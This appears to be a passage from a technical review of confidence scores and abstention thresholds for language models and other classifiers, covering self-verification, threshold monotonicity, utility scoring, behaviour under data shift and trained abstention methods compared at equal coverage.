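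Two of the scores come from rating each answer option. Summed likelihood rates an option by adding the logarithms of its token probabilities, and average likelihood divides that sum by the number of tokens so that long options aren't penalised. For both, softmax turns the ratings into probabilities, and the highest probability is the score. The third score, self-verification, requires a second run of the model. Phalod gave the model the question and the answer chosen by average likelihood, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the next token.

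Average likelihood gives a score that depends partly on how long the answers are, even though length is little guide to whether the model is right. Suppose a question has two options of equal length, and the sum for the first is 3 higher than the sum for the second. Summed likelihood gives a score of 0.95 whatever the length. Average likelihood also gives 0.95 if each option is one token long, but only 0.57 if each is ten tokens long, because the difference shrinks to 0.3. This may be part of the reason average likelihood performed badly, though Phalod doesn't establish the cause.

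The table shows how many questions three small models could answer with at most 10% of the answers wrong. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. The accuracy column covers the answers chosen by average likelihood.

| Model and questions | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage, average likelihood | Coverage, summed likelihood | Coverage, self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.2% | 0.9% | 33.4% | 46.3% |
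| Qwen-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 49.2% | 0.2% | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 53.4% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 52.9% | 0.4% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 43.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 46.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Qwen-7B could answer only about ten of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions with average likelihood as the confidence score, but almost half with self-verification. The answers were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the score. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one 55.5% of the time under average likelihood, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 88.6% of the time under self-verification. A perfect ranking would have allowed 66.9% coverage, because 60.2% of the answers were right and wrong answers making up another 6.7% could be accepted within the allowed error rate.

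The case for self-verification is weaker compared with summed likelihood, which needs no second run. On ARC-Challenge, self-verification added 13 points of coverage over summed likelihood for Qwen-7B, but barely more than one point for the other two models. At a 20% error limit, summed likelihood had slightly higher coverage even for Qwen-7B, at 67.9% against 66.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because summed likelihood sometimes changes the chosen answer as well as its score.

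On TruthfulQA, self-verification left Qwen-7B abstaining on 99.7% of the questions. It improved the overall ranking from 59.3% to 66.7% by the same measure and lowered the error rate at 50% coverage from 39.2% to 35.1%. But under a strict error limit, a few mistakes among the most confident answers are enough to keep coverage near zero. Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in its reasoning more easily than a falsehood it has learned, but notes that the two sets of questions differ in other ways. Changing the opening sentence of the verification prompt also raised Qwen-1.5B's ranking on TruthfulQA from 54.8% to 62.0%.

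All these coverage figures were calculated on the test questions with no margin for sampling error, so a threshold that guaranteed the error limit would accept fewer answers. Two other models, TinyLlama-1.1B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, got only about 28% of ARC-Challenge right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Even if a score had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, their coverage would have been only about 31% at a 10% error limit. None of the actual scores got either model above 0.1%.

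For TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, raising the self-verification threshold would have made the accepted answers less accurate. The model was wrong on 73.5% of all questions, 77.5% of the 80% with the highest self-verification scores, and 81.6% of the top-scoring half.

### When a higher threshold lowers the error rate

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising a threshold never reduces the accuracy of accepted predictions. For every pair of thresholds a and b, with a below b, the predictions that score from a up to b must be no more accurate on average than those that score b or higher. If this fails for any pair, raising the threshold from a to b reduces accuracy.

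The predictions accepted at threshold a are those between a and b plus those at b or above, so their accuracy is a weighted average of the two groups' accuracies. Raising the threshold to b removes the lower group, which can reduce accuracy only if that group is the more accurate one. This is why selective risk rose in the opening table of ten predictions when the upper threshold went from 0.75 to 0.85.

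If predictions with higher scores are always at least as likely to be right, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy among the accepted predictions. This simpler condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose three equal groups of predictions, ordered from lowest to highest score, have accuracies of 50%, 40% and 90%. The middle group violates the condition, but accuracy among the accepted predictions still rises from 60% to 65% to 90% as the threshold excludes the lower groups. Doku recommends sorting held-out predictions into bands by score and checking whether accuracy ever drops from one band to the next. That check would wrongly signal a problem in this example, and with wide bands it could also miss a real drop within a band.

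The condition concerns only accuracy and sets no minimum coverage. Doku tested it on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records, where a model assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose through all five score bands, from 23.1% in the lowest to 93.9% in the highest, so the score met the condition.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted assignments |
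|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

At the highest threshold, the system handled about 90 stays and left more than 9,900 to people. This is partly because the model was weak. Only 34.8% of its assignments were right, so even a perfect ranking could accept only about 35% of stays at 98.6% accuracy. The further drop from 35% to 0.9% comes from the confidence score, which rises with accuracy on average but is low for most correct assignments.

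Doku's main counterexample uses MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted how many stars a viewer would give a film, and the score was the number of earlier ratings available. For new viewers, this count covered only the film's earlier ratings. Abstaining on the lowest-scoring quarter of predictions for these viewers cut the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. The score worked because the errors came from a shortage of data, which the count measured.

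The result changed when Doku trained the model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones. Abstaining on the lowest-scoring tenth reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021 stars, but abstaining on a quarter raised it to 1.035. A viewer with hundreds of old ratings has a high score even if their taste has since changed. The error rose after three of the five increases in abstention, as often as when Doku abstained at random.

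Doku then tried resetting the thresholds as new ratings came in, using four consecutive blocks of 5,000. Over all four blocks, the error rose with abstention 14 times with resetting and 11 times without it. The higher total with resetting came from the first block, which had no earlier block to learn from. In the other three, the totals were 9 and 10, and the average error at 15% abstention was practically the same. Resetting made no real difference in these blocks because it moves the cutoff without changing how predictions are ranked by confidence, and the problem was in the ranking.

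Changing the score helped more. Doku trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. Abstaining on the most uncertain quarter of predictions reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001 stars, with only one small increase as more predictions were withheld. A score based on how recently the viewer had given a rating and the film had received one also beat the count, but combining the two gave worse results than recency alone. These differences are hundredths of a star, and Doku acknowledges that the evidence of failure under changing conditions comes mainly from this one dataset.

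A reversal can also come from a badly built score. On advertising data from Criteo, Doku first combined features of each browsing session using weights set by hand. Sessions in the low-confidence group led to a purchase 9.31% of the time, compared with 6.92% in the medium group. With logistic regression on the same features, the purchase rate rose with confidence, from 4.79% in the low group to 7.56% in the medium group and 14.48% in the high group. This test and two others on shopping data measured purchases, not whether predictions were right, so they support the claim about ordering but don't directly test selective accuracy.

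### Scoring a system that never answers

Common measures of a language model's reliability can favour a system that almost never answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first looks far more reliable because it gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But it answers only 4.95% of all questions correctly, compared with 72% for the second. A model that never answered would have the best possible result on wrong answers and the worst possible on correct ones, and its selective risk would be undefined.

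A utility score combines the two by fixing what an error costs. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give a correct answer 1 − τ points, a wrong answer −τ points and an abstention zero, where τ is a number between 0 and 1. If C of N questions get correct answers and E get wrong ones, the average utility is

U = [(1 − τ)C − τE] / N

When the system answers at least one question, this equals

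U = Coverage × (1 − Risk − τ)

A system that always abstains has C and E both equal to zero, so its utility is zero and there is no need to assign it a selective risk. To have positive utility, a system must get more than a share τ of its answers right. If its utility is negative, its users would be better off if it always abstained. The best policy is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 1 − τ, and the utility is that penalty minus Chow's average cost.

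At τ = 0.85, the cautious model in the example has a utility of 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007, and the other has 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. At τ = 0.95, the cautious model's utility is still positive, at 0.002, while the other's is −0.04. Their utilities are equal at τ of about 0.894. The utility score therefore doesn't penalize low coverage in itself, but a handful of safe answers adds little to it.

Terven and colleagues applied this measure to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model with 14 billion parameters, on 2,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA. For their basic filter, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct, used 500 labelled questions to convert the result into a calibrated probability, and released the answer if that probability exceeded τ. Their learned selector followed the same steps with a separate version of the model, trained on 8,000 labelled examples to judge answers.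 They applied both filters to the same answers.

| Filter | τ | Coverage | Selective risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 0.048 |
| Learned selector | 0.65 | about 41% | 16.2% | 0.077 |
| Basic filter | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.0002 |
| Learned selector | 0.85 | 20.9% | 11.3% | 0.008 |

At τ = 0.85, the basic filter released only two of 2,000 answers. Both were right, so its selective risk was zero, but its utility was also practically zero. The learned selector released about 418 answers under the same rule. Its advantage came from better ranking: it scored a right answer above a wrong one 85.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the basic filter.

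Terven and colleagues also checked whether the extra labels alone could explain the gain. They used the same 8,000 examples to refit the basic filter's probabilities without changing its underlying score. Average coverage over the two thresholds went from 20.2% to 20.1%. The extra labels shrank the abstention zone only when they were used to build a better score.

With the uncalibrated basic score, the filter released 71.0% of answers on average. Of those, 35.7% were wrong, and utility was −0.075. Calibration cut coverage to 20.2% and raised utility to 0.024, because the filter had been releasing the extra answers on the basis of probabilities that were too high.

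### Fixed thresholds on changed data

When the data change and the threshold stays fixed, coverage may fall while selective risk stays about the same, which is a useful response to harder inputs. Coverage may also fall almost to zero, or the system may keep accepting confident predictions that are now wrong much more often. Guarantees based on a calibration set don't rule out this last outcome, because they depend on later inputs resembling that set.

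In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that accepts images, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received up to 18 still frames from each video and stated its confidence along with its answer. Ortiz then repeated the test with six frames per video.

Without a threshold, the error rate rose from 23.6% in the first test to 27.4% in the second. With a fixed threshold of 0.71, the system abstained more often in the harder second test, and the answers it accepted were about as reliable as before. Coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while selective risk hardly changed, from 9.4% (18 errors in 191 accepted answers) to 9.3% (15 errors in 161). With only 161 accepted answers, the error rate in the second test can only be estimated as roughly 5% to 15%.

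Average confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804 when two-thirds of the frames were removed. Ortiz treats this as a failure, but a steep fall would not have been justified, because frames from one video repeat much of the same information and the error rate on all answers rose by only about four points. Ortiz's example of overconfidence is a question about how one dog holds another down. The model answered correctly from 18 frames with a confidence of 1.00, and wrongly from six frames with a confidence of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.71, the system would have abstained on the wrong answer.

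A separate measurement gives better evidence for Ortiz's concern. Ortiz asked for a single-letter answer and used the probability of the most likely letter as the score. With all the frames, accuracy was 82.4% and the average score was 0.871. With six frames taken only from the first half of each video, accuracy fell to 77.3%, but the average score only fell to 0.861. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to about 9, so a fixed threshold on this score would probably let through more errors.

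Terven and colleagues found a much larger failure when they moved their filters from TriviaQA to 500 questions from NQ-Open, a dataset built from questions people typed into a search engine. They kept the calibration and thresholds unchanged.

| Score and threshold | Change in data | Coverage before and after | Selective risk before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's stated confidence, 0.71 | 18 frames to 6 | 63.7% to 53.7% | 9.4% to 9.3% |
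| Basic filter, 0.65 | TriviaQA to NQ-Open | 40.2% to 21.2% | 23.0% to 63.2% |
| Learned selector, 0.65 | TriviaQA to NQ-Open | about 41% to 14.7% | 16.2% to 45.7% |
| Learned selector, 0.85 | TriviaQA to NQ-Open | 20.9% to 4.3% | 11.3% to 33.8% |
| Basic filter, 0.85 | TriviaQA to NQ-Open | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0% to 100% |

At τ = 0.65, the basic filter released 106 of the 500 answers, and 67 of them were wrong. Its utility was −0.060, worse than refusing every question. The learned selector was also worse than refusing every question at both thresholds, although it lost less than the basic filter at 0.65. At 0.85, the basic filter's coverage had already collapsed on the original data, and here it released only one answer, which was wrong. Because it released so little, its utility was −0.002, compared with −0.008 for the learned selector.

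Coverage is easy to monitor because it needs no labels, but someone has to check some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are still reliable. Coverage fell in the first four rows of the table, and a developer who could see only coverage might think these systems had all become suitably cautious. The digit network that accepted more than a thousand handwritten letters would also have looked normal to anyone who counted only its abstentions.

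Recalibrating the basic filter on NQ-Open would have stopped most of the wrong answers, but probably by emptying the acceptance zone. At a threshold of 0.65, the filter accepted the fifth of answers it was most confident in, and only 37% of those were right. Calibrated probabilities for most of them would be far below 0.65. The filter also ranked answers less accurately than before, with a right answer outscoring a wrong one 64.8% of the time instead of 77.9%.

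The error rates on NQ-Open are probably too high, because the grading program accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed one. In a review of 150 responses from both sets of questions, 40 of those marked wrong were right. The sample wasn't representative, so it can't be used to correct the overall rates. When Terven and colleagues applied the reviewed labels, the learned selector's average utility on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with a margin of error that includes zero.

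Gogulapati's framework is called ShiftGuard, but the study provides no evidence about distribution shift. The code can corrupt images to imitate changed data, but the reported run used no corruptions on its 10,000 test images. The total abstention that Gogulapati found with 250 calibration images therefore came from weak scores and a small calibration set. With 500 calibration images and the same 5% error target, entropy accepted 80.6% of the test images, and a score combining entropy, highest probability and distance accepted 67.7%.

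### Trained abstention at equal coverage

Developers can also train a language model to say "I don't know" instead of applying a threshold to its finished answers. The two approaches are hard to compare because a trained model usually has a single level of coverage (the share of questions it answers), and a model that answers fewer questions tends to make fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the threshold in each comparison so that both systems had the same coverage.

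They split selective risk into parts. Let r₀ be the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, and c the coverage. Let A be the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered, and D the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. Then

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

A threshold doesn't change any answers, so A is zero. In the opening table of ten predictions, r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.5, and three of the five predictions the system doesn't accept are wrong, so D is 0.6. The formula gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, the selective risk found earlier.

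The comparison covered three models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. R-Tuning trains a model on examples marked "sure" or "unsure". TruthRL and UCPO use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the answers that earned higher rewards in training. Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a threshold on semantic entropy for the starting model. They also tested their own combination, which trains the model only to answer correctly and then sets a threshold using a probe, a small classifier that estimates correctness from the model's internal activity. The table gives averages over the nine pairs of model and question set, with TruthRL's reward for abstaining set to zero.

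| Trained method | Coverage | Risk, trained abstention | Risk, threshold on starting model | Risk, accuracy training and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

A simple threshold on the starting model, without further training, beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL beat the threshold because it gave better answers, with a net gain equal to about 5% of the questions it answered. It was no better at choosing when to abstain, since about 84% of the questions each system declined to answer were ones the starting model would have got wrong.

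Training for accuracy and then using a probe gave a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across three settings of TruthRL's reward, and its average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower. This average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. The combination was about 5 points better on that model and 0.3 points worse on average on the other two. Accuracy training also weakened some of the models' own confidence scores, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, but the probe did not weaken because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training.

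None of the trained models abstained on every question, but some abstained on most. With the reward for abstaining at zero, TruthRL's version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions but only 19.7% of PopQA questions, many of which concern little-known subjects. Raising or lowering the reward by half a point hardly affected these figures. On TriviaQA, coverage was 72.7% when an abstention earned half a point and 73.9% when it lost half a point. When an abstention lost a full point, the same as a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything, but coverage dropped abruptly when that loss was reduced to 0.9 points.

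Terven and colleagues explain one reason such rewards give poor control. Their version of reinforcement learning samples several responses to a question and credits each according to how far its reward exceeds the average for the others. If every response attempts an answer, raising τ lowers all the rewards equally, so the differences between them don't change. The penalty directly affects training only when the sample contains both answers and abstentions.

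Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B in four ways, three times each. On TriviaQA, the best of the four had an average utility of 0.009 and the other three had negative utilities, while the learned selector averaged 0.042. The reinforcement-learning results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues draw no conclusion about which training choices help. Training the selector three times took about 2 hours of computing time, compared with 24 for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

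The trained models also responded weakly to the threshold stated in their instructions. On a fixed set of 200 TriviaQA questions, raising τ from 0.60 to 0.95 lowered the best trained model's coverage only from 29.8% to 24.5%. About a quarter of its answers at 0.95 were wrong, and its utility was −0.048. Over the same range, the learned selector's coverage fell from 45.7% to 1.3%. It made no errors at 0.95, and its utility of 0.0007 was slightly better than that of abstaining on every question.
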